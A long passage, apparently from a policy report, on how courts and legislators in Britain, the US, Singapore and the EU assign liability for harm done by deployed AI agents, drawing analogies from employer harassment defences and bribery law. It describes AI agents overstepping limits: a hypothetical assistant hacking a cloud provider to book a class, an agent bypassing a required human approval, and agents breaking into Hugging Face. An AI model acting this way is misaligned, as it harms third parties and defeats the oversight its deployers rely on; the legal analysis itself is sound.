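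In *Kolstad v. American Dental Association* (1999), five of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices held that an employer does not owe punitive damages for a manager's discriminatory decision if that decision went against the employer's good-faith efforts to obey the law. They worried that, without some protection, employers would have a reason not to train their managers. Punitive damages depend on whether the wrongdoer knew that he might be breaking federal law, and training provides evidence that he knew, so it could cost the employer money, much as a deployer's logs can cost the deployer.

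Under the *Kolstad* defence, a careful employer avoids punitive damages but still compensates the victim for the harm its manager did, so the rule resembles the composite liability that Arlen and Kraakman recommend. The amount at stake is fairly small, though, because federal law caps punitive damages and most compensation other than lost pay at a combined $300,000 per claimant, even for the largest employers.

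### Most companies already had a programme

The rulings of 1998 can't have caused most of what employers did about harassment. By 1997, according to the sociologists Frank Dobbin and Alexandra Kalev (2020), 75% of American companies had mandatory training that explained which behaviour was illegal and how to complain, and 95% had grievance procedures. The Supreme Court had recognised harassment claims in 1986 without settling when employers were liable, and companies had prepared for the possibility that they would be. Under the 1998 decisions, the kind of programme they already had could protect them.

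It therefore mattered whether courts would examine these programmes closely, and Krawiec, a law professor, found that many did not. Krawiec's *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* describes lower courts that treated a policy and a complaint procedure as enough to show reasonable care, though the Supreme Court had never said they were. One appeals court ruled for a Tennessee state agency that had a policy, a complaint procedure the employee had not used, and a two-hour training session. Courts also treated a policy as indispensable, and another appeals court held that an employer without a specific policy on sexual harassment could never prove the defence.

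In a case about a supermarket chain, the claimant had complained informally to three managers. The court held that the company did not know about the harassment because its policy did not name those managers as people to receive complaints. The policy was supposed to help the company learn about harassment, but it helped the company avoid responsibility for what three of its managers already knew.

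Krawiec warns that such rulings reward cheap programmes that exist only on paper, and also push honest companies to buy extra procedures of doubtful value because they fear the courts. In her view, lawyers and consultants encourage both, because the law is vague and they are paid to tell companies what it probably requires. She does not accuse most managers of bad faith.

### How often judges looked behind the policy

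*When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) examined a random sample of 1,024 federal opinions in employment discrimination cases from 1965 to 1999. It found that judges increasingly took the mere presence of formal procedures, such as grievance systems and evaluation schemes, to mean that an employer had not discriminated. Judges did this most when claimants had little power and when the case depended on something the judges could not observe.

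Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose*, used the same sample to test whether this deference was associated with case outcomes. Trained law students read each opinion and recorded how the judge treated 45 kinds of rules, offices and practices. They counted a judge as deferring if the judge relied on a procedure without asking whether it was adequate, or despite strong evidence that it was inadequate. They did not count it as deference if the judge genuinely examined the procedure, even briefly.

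On average, each opinion contained 0.40 procedures that the judge accepted without scrutiny, 0.22 examined and found adequate, and 0.20 examined and found inadequate. So judges accepted about half of the procedures they relied on or assessed without examining them, and rejected almost half of those they examined. They were probably more likely to examine a procedure when a claimant had already found a flaw in it, so we can't assume that half of the unexamined procedures were inadequate too. But it would be surprising if nearly all of them were adequate.

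Employees won at least part of their case in 43% of the opinions. After controlling for the type of claim, the stage of the case, the judge's politics and other factors, Krieger and colleagues found that employers were much more likely to win outright when the judge deferred. The effect was larger among liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favour employees. The study can't show that deference caused all of these wins, because a judge who already thinks a claim is weak may not examine the employer's procedures. Most of the opinions also predate the 1998 defence, so they show that judges were already in the habit of deferring when it was introduced.

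A New York case from 2000 shows that lenient review of harassment policies continued after the Supreme Court's guidance. An employee of Baccarat argued that the company's policy was defective because it required her to complain first to her immediate supervisor, who was the alleged harasser, and did not promise protection against retaliation. The judge acknowledged the reporting requirement but ruled for the company, writing that "any reasonable policy will do". Two years earlier, the Supreme Court had rejected Boca Raton's defence partly because the city's policy did not assure employees that they could bypass a harassing supervisor when making a complaint.

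### Whether harassment fell

Harassment may well have declined since the 1990s, at least in some workplaces. In surveys by the Merit Systems Protection Board, an agency that oversees the federal civil service, about 44% of female federal employees reported unwanted sexual attention in 1994, and about 21% did in 2016. It is hard to tell whether the defence contributed, because attitudes and the workforce also changed in those years and there is no comparison group of employers without the defence. Formal complaints are a poor guide to how common harassment is, because most people who experience it never file one.

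In research published in 2019, Dobbin and Kalev followed 805 companies over 32 years to find out which anti-harassment programmes worked. They looked at how the proportion of women in management changed after each company introduced a programme. Women often leave their jobs after being harassed, so Dobbin and Kalev reasoned that an effective programme should help a company keep its female managers and the women who might become managers.

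Training that told all employees what was forbidden tended to backfire. After companies introduced it, the share of white women in management fell by about 5% over several years. Dobbin and Kalev think such training makes men defensive by treating them as suspects. The number of women managers also fell after companies introduced grievance procedures, which fits surveys in which many people who complained reported retaliation.

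Training that taught managers to recognise early signs of harassment and step in did better. The share of white women in management then rose by about 6% and that of Black women by about 5%, though results varied with how many women were already managers. The number of women in management is only an indirect measure of harassment, and companies choose when to introduce a programme, so these results are less conclusive than an experiment would be. Still, a court that checked only whether a company had provided training would have given both kinds the same credit.

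Other research on compliance programmes is mostly discouraging. Krawiec found only three large studies of the measures that American sentencing guidelines recommend, such as codes of conduct, training and internal reporting, and none found that they reduced lawbreaking. One found more wilful and repeated violations of workplace safety law at companies with more of the recommended measures. The researchers suspected that the measures were for show, but companies may also adopt such programmes because they have been in trouble. In a study of ethics codes, hardly any of the 57 employees interviewed at four large Canadian companies could name an occasion when the code had changed what they did.

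Measures that set a goal someone has to meet have had better results. Krieger and colleagues cite research by Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006), which found that setting hiring and promotion goals and timetables in agreements with a federal agency increased the number of women and minority managers, while diversity training and networking programmes did little. An employer can claim to have fulfilled a training duty just by holding a session, but it has to hire people to meet a hiring goal.

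### Britain's offence of failing to prevent bribery

Before the Bribery Act 2010, by contrast, British prosecutors found it hard to convict large companies of bribery because they generally had to prove that someone at the very top was involved. Section 7 of the Act, in force since July 2011, makes a commercial organisation guilty if a person associated with it bribes someone to win business or a business advantage for it. An associated person is anyone who performs services for the organisation, including employees, subsidiaries and outside agents. The organisation has a defence if it proves, on the balance of probabilities, that it had "adequate procedures" to prevent such bribery.

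The Act does not define adequate procedures, but the Ministry of Justice published guidance in 2011 based on six principles: procedures proportionate to the risk, commitment from the top, risk assessment, due diligence on business partners, communication and training, and monitoring and review. A small company that works only in Britain might manage with oral briefings, while a multinational that sells through agents in corrupt countries needs much more. A company that departs from the guidance may still have a defence, and only a court can decide whether its procedures were adequate.

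In the Bribery Act's first decade, only one company, Skansen Interiors, put the defence to a jury. Skansen was a London office-refurbishment firm with about 30 employees. In 2013 its managing director agreed to bribe a project manager at a property company to help Skansen win contracts worth about £6 million. He paid £10,000 and planned to pay another £29,000. A new chief executive became suspicious, stopped the last payment, investigated, dismissed the managing director and reported the bribery to the authorities.

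At the trial in 2018, Skansen argued that a small firm with one open-plan office did not need elaborate controls. It had general policies on honesty, its contracts prohibited bribery, and its payment checks had stopped the largest bribe. But it had no specific anti-bribery policy at the time, had not trained staff on the Act and had nobody in charge of compliance. The jury convicted the company, but it had been dormant for years and had no money for a fine, so the judge imposed no punishment.

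The case suggests that general good intentions are not enough, but we can learn little from it about what would have been, because juries do not give reasons. We don't know whether a two-page policy would have saved Skansen, or whether the jurors thought the payment checks were too slow. The verdict was also a poor reward for the people who uncovered and reported the bribery, since prosecutors went ahead against a company that had already stopped trading. Prosecutors wanted to show other firms that they needed proper procedures, but some firms may instead have concluded that reporting is risky.

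Large companies usually settle. Under a deferred prosecution agreement, a company accepts penalties and conditions, a judge approves the terms, and prosecutors drop the charge if the company complies. The first such agreement, with Standard Bank in 2015, shows how responsibility can become unclear when companies work together. The bank and a sister company in Tanzania were raising $600 million for the Tanzanian government. They increased their fee, and the extra $6 million went to a local firm whose chairman ran the country's tax authority. Standard Bank had left the checks on that firm to its sister company, and its own policy did not make clear what staff in London should do when two parts of the group worked together. It paid about $25 million in penalties and repaid profits and $7 million in compensation to Tanzania. A judge reviewed these facts, but the bank never defended its procedures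 against a prosecutor's evidence.

It is also unclear how far the Act reduced bribery. In a government survey of 500 small and medium-sized British exporters, published in 2015, about two-thirds had heard of the Act and about 42% had procedures to prevent bribery. The survey measured awareness and paperwork rather than bribery, and companies have obvious reasons not to tell a government surveyor whether they still pay bribes.

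### The newer fraud offence

Parliament used the same design in the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023. Since September 2025, a large organisation has been criminally liable if an associated person commits fraud to benefit it or, in some circumstances, its clients. An organisation is large if it meets at least two of three thresholds: more than 250 employees, more than £36 million in turnover and more than £18 million in assets. The organisation has a defence if it had the prevention procedures that it was reasonable to expect in the circumstances, or if it was not reasonable to expect any.

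"Reasonable" sounds easier to satisfy than "adequate", since a procedure that failed was arguably inadequate by definition. A House of Lords committee that reviewed the Bribery Act in 2019 thought the two words should mean the same in practice. The government's guidance on fraud uses nearly the same six principles as its bribery guidance, but is firmer about written risk assessments, saying it will rarely be reasonable not to have done one. It also advises companies to record why they decided against a particular control. That record could show a court that someone had thought about the risk, or it could be only a routine form completed once a year.

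The new offence covers only conduct after it came into force, and investigations of large companies take years, so courts have had few chances to decide what counts as reasonable. A similar offence of failing to prevent the facilitation of tax evasion came into force in 2017, and prosecutors brought the first charge under it only in 2025.

In the meantime, companies are relying on guidance and on advisers' interpretations of it, as Krawiec describes in American law. Vague principles make it harder to copy a checklist from a statute, but consultants can soon write one. If courts then judge companies by what is usual in their industry, the consultants' checklist becomes the standard.

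### When a defence changes conduct

Under British harassment law, an employer has a defence if it took all reasonable steps to prevent the harassment. In *Allay (UK) Ltd v Gehlen* (2021), the employer had trained its staff on equality and harassment, but a worker still made racist remarks to a colleague, and managers who knew about them did not deal with them properly. An employment tribunal concluded that the training had gone stale, and the appeal tribunal agreed that the employer should have refreshed it. The tribunal used the managers' behaviour as evidence of whether the training worked. In the American Baccarat case, by contrast, the judge disregarded a witness's account of why employees were afraid to use the procedure.

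If a court asks what a procedure achieved, employers have a reason to check this before a case arises. Boca Raton would have had to check whether its lifeguards had received the harassment policy, and Standard Bank whether anyone had really looked into the Tanzanian firm. If a court asks only whether a policy exists, an employer gains little by checking and may be better off not knowing. But judging by results can go too far, since every case that reaches court involves a procedure that failed at least once. It would be fairer to judge the procedure by its record before the incident: whether people used it, what problems it caught and what the company changed in response.

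It also matters who can act on a warning. Training managers to step in seems to have worked better than telling everyone the rules. The case of the three supermarket managers shows how a formal reporting channel can keep a warning from counting. A defence that credits an employer for having such a channel, but ignores warnings that arrive by another route, rewards the employer for keeping the channel narrow.

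The defences also differ in what happens when a judge wrongly accepts a programme that exists only on paper. Under the 1998 defence the employee loses her compensation, whereas under *Kolstad* she still recovers her losses and the employer avoids only punitive damages. The British offences are closer to *Kolstad*, because the main penalty is a fine and the defence does not remove any separate civil claim. Lawmakers can more easily justify experimenting with a prevention defence where its failure would weaken deterrence than where it would leave an injured person without compensation.

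The warehouse would be at a disadvantage under a defence that did remove its claim. Edelman and colleagues found that judges deferred most to formal procedures when the claimant had little power and the important facts were hard to observe. A small company suing over a stranger's AI agent may well be in that position, unless the law gives it access to the agent's logs and the deployer's record of earlier failures.

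## What the law now asks of firms that deploy AI agents

Deployers of AI agents do not yet have their own due-care defence like those available to German employers and British companies. An article in Solicitors Journal found no comprehensive liability rules for agents and no court decision that directly addresses the question. Lawyers therefore have to use older law to work out what a deployer owes, and in July 2026 a group in England published a long attempt to do so.

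### The English statement

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's legal statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, concludes that contract, negligence and product liability can handle unintended harm without special rules for AI, as Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) reports. Six barristers drafted the statement. The taskforce has government backing, and its chair, Sir Geoffrey Vos, is one of the country's most senior judges. The statement does not bind any court, but courts have often cited the taskforce's earlier statements on digital assets, according to *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* by Whittaker, who belonged to the statement's expert group.

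The taskforce rejected vicarious liability for the acts of an AI system. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that a firm can be vicariously liable only for another legal person who is itself liable, and an AI agent is not a legal person. If a clerk at the distributor had carelessly told the purchasing agent to try any password it found, the distributor would be vicariously liable for the clerk's mistake. The warehouse's claim may therefore depend on finding a human mistake, which becomes harder as the distributor leaves fewer people in the process.

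Some defendants owe duties they cannot delegate. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* gives the taskforce's example of a public hospital trust that uses another company's diagnostic tool. The trust could be liable for a fault in the tool even if it took every reasonable step to keep patients safe, and would then have to seek a contribution from the developer. Employers owe their staff a similar duty. But these duties protect people who already have a relationship with the defendant, so they would not help the warehouse.

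The remaining basis for a claim is negligence. An English claimant must prove that the defendant owed it a duty of care and was careless, and that this carelessness caused a foreseeable loss. The taskforce thinks that careless users of AI and developers of narrowly targeted applications are likely to be liable for foreseeable harm. The developer of a general-purpose model usually is not, because people can use such a model in so many ways. In the warehouse case, this would leave most of the risk with the distributor and the company that sold it the agent. A&O Shearman calls firms in this position the "squeezed middle" because they may be unable to pass the liability on to the model's developer by contract.

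### When the agent acts on its own

Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports that the taskforce's statement considers a developer or deployer, or both, highly likely to be liable for harm from an AI acting autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". Much would depend on what the AI can do, how autonomous it is and "the degree of supervision that is exercised or should have been exercised".

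Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) discusses this under causation, where a court asks whether a later event breaks the link between the defendant's carelessness and the harm. A criminal who misuses an AI system will usually break the link to its developer or deployer, just as a criminal who stabs someone breaks the link to the knife's manufacturer. The taskforce thinks that an AI system's own act usually does not break the link, partly because there might then be nobody to hold responsible. On this reading, liability is not strict, as it might first appear, because the warehouse must still prove that the distributor was careless. If it does, the distributor cannot escape liability by blaming the agent.

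If a sensible distributor would have installed the filter that limits the agent to twelve suppliers' websites, leaving it out was careless, and the agent's decision to log in at the warehouse is no excuse. If the distributor did install the filter and the agent got round it in a way nobody could have expected, the warehouse probably loses its case.

The amount of supervision a court would require in less obvious cases is harder to predict. The taskforce gives the most detail about professionals, who are likely to be negligent if they fail to oversee an AI system's outputs or to check that a new system suits the task. Deployers cannot simply adopt the rule about overseeing outputs, because firms use agents so that nobody has to approve each step. Courts will probably look at industry guidance and expert evidence, as the taskforce expects them to for professionals. The standard could then be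 close to what most deployers already do, which is how weak harassment policies came to satisfy American judges.

The taskforce's view of missing evidence is more favourable to outsiders. If a defendant's failure to keep records makes it hard to establish what happened, a court can draw inferences or treat the claimant's evidence more generously. The parties could also run simulations to test whether a different guardrail would have prevented the harm. This would reduce the advantage a deployer gains under negligence by logging nothing. But judges decide case by case whether to draw an inference, so the warehouse could not rely on one when deciding whether to sue.

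If several firms were careless and nobody can prove that any one of them made the difference, a court may ask whether each materially contributed to the damage. Mishcon de Reya note that English courts already apply this test in industrial disease and clinical negligence cases. The test could help an outsider harmed by a chain of agents from different companies, though only against the companies that were careless. The warehouse's leaked password could reduce the damages it receives but would not defeat its claim, because contributory negligence is only a partial defence in England.

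The taskforce also thinks a software developer may be more likely to owe a duty of care if it has issued updates to address risks. A&O Shearman find this surprising, because it seems to penalise developers for making their products safer. They expect developers' fear of being found careless to outweigh the incentive to withhold updates. The Japanese dementia case created a similar problem for relatives, who were more likely to be liable the more they helped.

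The taskforce is less confident about highly autonomous agents, and accepts that courts may find it hard to hold AI providers liable for them without developing the existing law. The Law Gazette reported that the taskforce also saw possible "liability gaps" where nobody can prove what caused an autonomous system's decision. If nobody was at fault, the loss normally stays with the victim. Britain's strict product liability law helps victims only where the AI is part of a physical product, though the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, is reviewing that limit.

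### An agent that breaks in to book a class

A working group in Singapore tested similar negligence rules on a case much like the warehouse's. The group had more than 20 members from government, universities, law firms and companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta. IMDA, a government agency, published the group's conclusions as *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* in May 2026, two months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

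In the group's hypothetical case, Alice uses a personal assistant agent built by company Y. She keeps her card details in a document hosted by Z, a cloud provider, and tells the agent to ask her before it does anything sensitive or high-impact. She instructs it to sign up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight. Z's service is down for maintenance then, so the agent hacks into Z's servers to get the document. The hack prolongs the outage and exposes other customers' files, and some of those customers lose money to identity thieves.

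Z and its customers would face difficulties at almost every step of a negligence claim. First, Y may not have had a close enough relationship with them to owe them a duty of care, since Y would otherwise owe one to the whole world. One possible reply is that companies intend their agents to be used at scale and are expected to keep them secure. Some members also thought a firm with more control over how an agent operates should have its potential victims in mind.

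To decide who had been careless, the group asked what each party could control. Y could have tested whether the agent obeyed instructions and given Alice better means of oversight. The group treated Alice as an ordinary user and doubted that she should have to watch a general-purpose agent all the time. A business deployer controls more than an ordinary user. According to IMDA, it can add guardrails, design procedures for human oversight, and set which data the agent may read, change or delete. The deployer's possible errors include giving the agent the wrong kind of task and failing to test or monitor it periodically.

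The group suggested matching human oversight to the risk. Routine actions could go ahead with monitoring, while a person would have to authorise significant ones. But one member described an agent that had fixed a bug and needed approval to release the fix from the head of engineering, who was off work in another time zone. The agent found a way round the approval and released the fix. A deployer that relies on approvals therefore has to make sure the agent cannot bypass them.

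Causation would also be hard to prove. In the hypothetical case, the agent's written reasoning shows that it recognised the hack as a high-impact action but went ahead because Alice was asleep and the class might fill up. This suggests that clearer instructions from Alice would have made no difference. But a model's written reasoning does not always accurately explain why it acted, so a court would need to be careful with it.

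The group disagreed most about foreseeability. Liability generally requires that the type of harm was foreseeable, but not exactly how it would happen. A company that runs a trading agent can foresee that the agent may cause financial losses, so it might be liable even if the agent causes them by stealing from other users' accounts. The result depends on how broadly a court describes the harm. "Damage to other firms' data" is a fairly foreseeable result of giving an agent internet access, but "damage from logging in to a stranger's maintenance page" sounds much less foreseeable.

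Some members argued that firms that use agents accept the risk because everyone knows agents behave unexpectedly. Taken literally, this would make almost any harm foreseeable, and the group doubted that the argument would work without a defined type of harm. The group thought that hacking a cloud provider might count as an abnormal escalation from running errands. That view became harder to defend in July, when the Hugging Face break-in gave deployers a public example of agents attacking a third party's systems. It still has some force because those agents were taking part in a security test, unlike a purchasing agent.

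The group also considered strict liability. A defined set of firms, such as the model's developer and the deployer, could all be liable to the victim and divide the cost among themselves later, or one firm could pay first and recover money from the others. To limit liability, the law could cap damages or restrict how many steps removed from the agent a victim may be. A limit of one step would presumably protect Z but not the customers whose identities were stolen.

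Under strict liability, a firm still saves money by preventing accidents, unless it cannot pay damages or its monitoring makes it easier to trace. Some members were therefore only partly right to object that strict liability would treat careful and careless firms alike and so discourage safeguards.

### Whether an agent is like an employee

Legal scholars have proposed closing these gaps by treating an AI agent like an employee. Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, argues for applying *respondeat superior*, the American rule on employers' liability. Other scholars compare AI systems to products, animals or slaves. Lior points out that the AI system cannot pay under any of these comparisons, so the law must find a human owner or keeper who controls it. In Lior's view, that person is in effect a principal and should be strictly liable for what the AI does. The principal can take precautions,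 insure against accidents and decide how much to use the AI, while the victim can do very little.

These are good reasons for making someone other than the victim pay, but they do not show clearly who should. Lior lets the definition of "principal" vary, provided it means whoever is in control, and both the distributor and the developer control part of what a purchasing agent does. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) likewise treats it as plausible that courts could extend *respondeat superior* to AI agents acting for their designers or users.

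Huberman (2021), in *A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm*, argues that negligence law is inconsistent because someone who does a job carelessly may have to pay for the damage, while someone who takes reasonable care in deploying a machine may owe nothing when the machine does the same job badly. Huberman proposes that courts compare the machine's behaviour with what they would expect of a reasonable person in the circumstances. Behaviour below that standard would count as a wrong by the machine, and the deployer would have to pay if it happened in the course of the deployment.

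Huberman uses the idea of characteristic risk, from the case of the drunken sailor and the drydock, to decide what belongs to a deployment. A reasonable purchasing clerk would not log in to a stranger's system with a leaked password, so the agent's conduct would count as a wrong. A purchasing agent that searches the internet is bound to come across other companies' login pages, so the break-in would probably also fall within the course of deployment. The distributor would then have to pay, however well it had supervised the agent. But if an ordinary search by the agent crashed the warehouse's fragile website, the warehouse would get nothing, because a careful clerk could have done the same.

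Huberman was writing mainly about physical machines, such as self-driving cars and surgical robots. The comparison with a reasonable person works well enough for software that does a clerk's job, but less well when the software does things no clerk could, such as sending thousands of requests a second or running a hundred copies at once.

The main objection, which the English taskforce accepted, is that an AI agent has no legal personality and no duties to break. The 2006 *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American agency law, presents a similar obstacle because it treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. Huberman replies that the law could recognise machines as "pure legal agents", whose acts have consequences for their deployers although the machines have no rights or duties. Agency normally requires both sides to consent and the agent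 to be loyal. In Huberman's view, these requirements exist because human agents have interests of their own, which machines lack.

A legislature could create such a category, but it would be a large step for a judge, particularly in England, where the taskforce's statement now weighs against it. Another objection is that an AI agent has no assets. This is mostly a reason to make the deployer pay, but it also changes the effect of vicarious liability. An employer is liable in addition to the employee, and English and Canadian employers generally have a right to recover the money from the employee. A deployer would be liable alone, with nobody below it to recover from.

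Huberman also opposes the more modest alternative of reducing the claimant's burden of proof, which is one effect of a due-care defence. He thinks this obscures why a particular defendant owes a particular victim anything, and that it still treats autonomous machines as ordinary products. But the German employers' rule has a clear enough basis in the employer's own presumed fault, and a statute could presume the same of deployers.

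### Firms that tried to disown their AI

Courts have been unsympathetic to firms that treat their AI systems as separate parties. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The airline's actual policy did not allow applications after travel, and the airline refused to pay.

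In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages. Air Canada had argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot's answers were accurate.

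The English taskforce similarly thinks a court would probably treat what a business's website chatbot tells customers as a statement by the business, according to Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*. In June 2026, a German court also rejected Google's attempt to distance itself from its AI-written search summaries.

Both cases concerned words that a company presented to the public on its own service, not an agent acting on a stranger's systems. Moffatt was also a customer, so it was easy to see why the airline owed him accurate information. The warehouse has no such relationship with the distributor, and the distributor never presented the break-in as something it had approved. The cases suggest that a deployer is unlikely to avoid liability by calling its agent an independent actor, but they do not establish what supervision it owes to outsiders.

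The Singapore case *Quoine v B2C2* (2020) illustrates how courts look to the people behind a program when judging what it did. After a fault at Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange, trading programs made deals at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine wanted to undo the deals and argued that B2C2, the trader on the other side, had known of the mistake. The majority looked at what B2C2's programmer knew when he wrote its software, and found that he had not known of any mistake. That approach suits a program that follows fixed rules, but it would be much harder to apply to an agent whose actions neither its developer nor its deployer anticipated.

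Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still raise other defences, such as evidence about causation or foreseeability, or evidence that someone else was partly at fault.

AB 316 therefore bars only one defense, that the agent acted on its own. The distributor can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do, and a jury may find it hard to tell these arguments apart. The statute does not make deployers strictly liable or reverse the burden of proof, so in a negligence case the warehouse must still prove that the distributor was careless. The statute is probably most useful against a company whose only defense is the agent's autonomy and which has no evidence of its own precautions.

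### European duties that do not pay victims

The European Union imposes supervision duties on deployers, but mostly keeps them separate from the rules on compensation. Article 26 of its AI Act applies to firms that use high-risk AI systems, such as those for screening job applicants or assessing people's creditworthiness. A deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign human oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to carry it out. It must also monitor the system and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a serious risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

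These duties cover much of what supervising an AI agent involves, and they require the deployer to keep evidence. But the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the first group of high-risk systems. They also depend on what a system is for, and ordering valves is not a listed high-risk use. The distributor would therefore have no duties under Article 26, even though its agent could damage a stranger's business.

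A deployer that breaks Article 26 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. The outsider can complain to the authorities, but the Act does not give it a claim for damages. To seek damages, the outsider would have to sue under national law and persuade the court that a breach of the Act also amounts to fault.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have let a claimant establish the fault of a high-risk system's user by proving that the user had failed to monitor the system or follow its instructions. The directive also contained a presumption of causality and would have let courts order firms to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

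The EU has adopted a revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It treats software and AI systems as products and makes manufacturers strictly liable for damage caused by defects. If a claimant faces excessive technical difficulty in proving a claim, courts can presume that the product was defective, that the defect caused the damage, or both. Courts can also order the defendant to disclose evidence.

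A firm that only deploys someone else's agent is usually not a manufacturer. It becomes one if it develops the agent for its own use or presents it under its own name. It can also become one if it substantially modifies the agent outside the original manufacturer's control. Choosing a spending limit on a settings page is probably not a substantial modification, but retraining a customer-service agent to control industrial equipment may well be.

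Even then, the warehouse could not claim under the directive, because only natural persons can claim and the directive does not cover data used for professional purposes. Z, in the Singapore case, could not claim either, because it is a company. The victims of identity theft would probably fail too, since the directive does not cover purely financial losses or breaches of privacy on their own. A person could claim if a defective agent destroyed their family photographs. Europe's strict liability law therefore covers AI agents but excludes much of the harm that office agents are likely to do.

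### What a deployer must prove, and to whom

| Rule | To whom the deployer answers | What the other side must establish | What the deployer has to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence in England and Singapore | The outsider | Duty, carelessness, causation and foreseeable loss | Nothing at first, but evidence of good supervision helps it |
| Negligence in California under AB 316 | The outsider | Largely the same | Nothing at first, and it cannot rely on the AI's autonomy |
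| Vicarious liability as Huberman proposes | The outsider | That the agent behaved worse than a reasonable person | Good supervision is no defence |
| Article 26 of the EU AI Act | Public authorities | A breach of the deployer's duties | That it kept logs, monitored the system and assigned competent people to oversee it |
| EU Product Liability Directive | A natural person, if the deployer counts as a manufacturer | A defect, damage and a causal link, with some presumptions | Only a specific defence, such as that nobody could then have discovered the defect |

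Under present law, an outsider harmed by an AI agent generally has to prove that the deployer supervised it poorly. The EU will require some deployers to document good supervision, but this documentation is meant for regulators. Financial regulators take a similar approach. Hong Kong's banking regulator, quoted in Solicitors Journal, holds bank boards accountable for all AI-driven decisions, but that does not settle whether a bank must compensate an outsider.

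Deployers would come closest to having a due-care defence under German law, if a court extended the employers' rule in section 831 to software by analogy. The distributor would then have to prove to the warehouse that it had taken due care. Otherwise, the distributor could satisfy a regulator with its logs and never show them to the warehouse, unless a court ordered it to hand them over.

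## Proposals for strict liability and the fault-based bills that compete with them

Several American proposals would make it easier for third parties to recover their losses from AI companies, but they differ on whether a careful company should have to pay. The proposals closest to strict liability target developers, while most of those that cover deployers require some kind of fault. Congress has passed none of the federal bills, and any still pending when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

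### Strict liability for developers

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns about the dangers of advanced AI, published two model bills for state legislatures. The stricter one, Tsalidis's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), or ARCH Act, treats developing and releasing a frontier model as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting. The developer would pay for any catastrophic harm the model caused, however careful the developer had been. The developer could not use as a defense that the model had acted autonomously or unexpectedly.

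Under this bill, catastrophic harm means at least 100 deaths, serious injury or illness to at least 500 people, significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or more than $1 billion of property damage within twelve months. Deaths and injuries can come from one event or add up over a year across all of a developer's models. The warehouse would get nothing. Even if its wiped records counted as property damage, reaching the threshold would take more than 12,500 accidents of that size in a year. The Hugging Face break-in probably did not qualify as catastrophic harm either.

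The ARCH Act covers only developers that have carried out a training run above a set amount of computation, provisionally 10²⁶ operations. It would not cover a company that built an equally dangerous model with less computation and had never done a run that large. Developers that publish a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it, would be liable for five years for what others do with it, but only if the resulting catastrophe was reasonably foreseeable.

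Independent deployers would owe nothing under the ARCH Act, though victims could still sue them for negligence. The bill would also void any contract that made a deployer reimburse a frontier developer for its liability.

Two federal drafts would apparently reach smaller accidents. One is Representative Trahan's discussion draft of 7 October 2026, the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act (Targeted News Service). Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* says it aims to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers for damages. Strict liability would do that, but so would a reversed burden of proof or a right to see the developer's records.

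The draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, as Transformer, a publication on AI policy, reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Whether this liability is strict depends on the defences available. Under a strict rule, a developer would be liable for a break-in it did not intend even if it had been careful, whereas a fault-based rule would hold it liable only if it had been careless.

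### What would change if deployers were the target

The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) explains why its bill singles out developers. Only a few companies train frontier models, and only they have the evidence about how those models were designed and tested. Developers also use contracts to shift liability to smaller firms that have little ability to test or fix the model.

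These reasons are weaker for the purchasing agent. The distributor that ran it probably could not test the underlying model, but only the distributor could decide that this agent needed access to twelve websites and no others. If the developer alone paid for accidents, it would recover the cost through its prices. A distributor that gave its agent access to the whole internet would then pay the same price as one that had installed a filter, unless the developer could tell them apart. A strictly liable deployer would pay for accidents that resulted from its own choices, including the choice to use an agent at all.

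But there are far more deployers than frontier developers, and many are small firms that could not pay a large judgment. Strict liability would also make them pay for flaws they could not see. A legislature could let them recover the money from the developer, but a small firm might go out of business before collecting it. Imposing strict liability on deployers would probably take a statute, because using agents is becoming too common for American courts to impose it themselves.

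The institute's second model bill, Tsalidis's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), does cover deployers. If a defective frontier model causes harm, the developer, distributors and deployers are jointly and severally liable, as long as their own conduct was a proximate cause. This means the warehouse could collect the whole $80,000 from any liable firm, which could then seek a contribution from the others.

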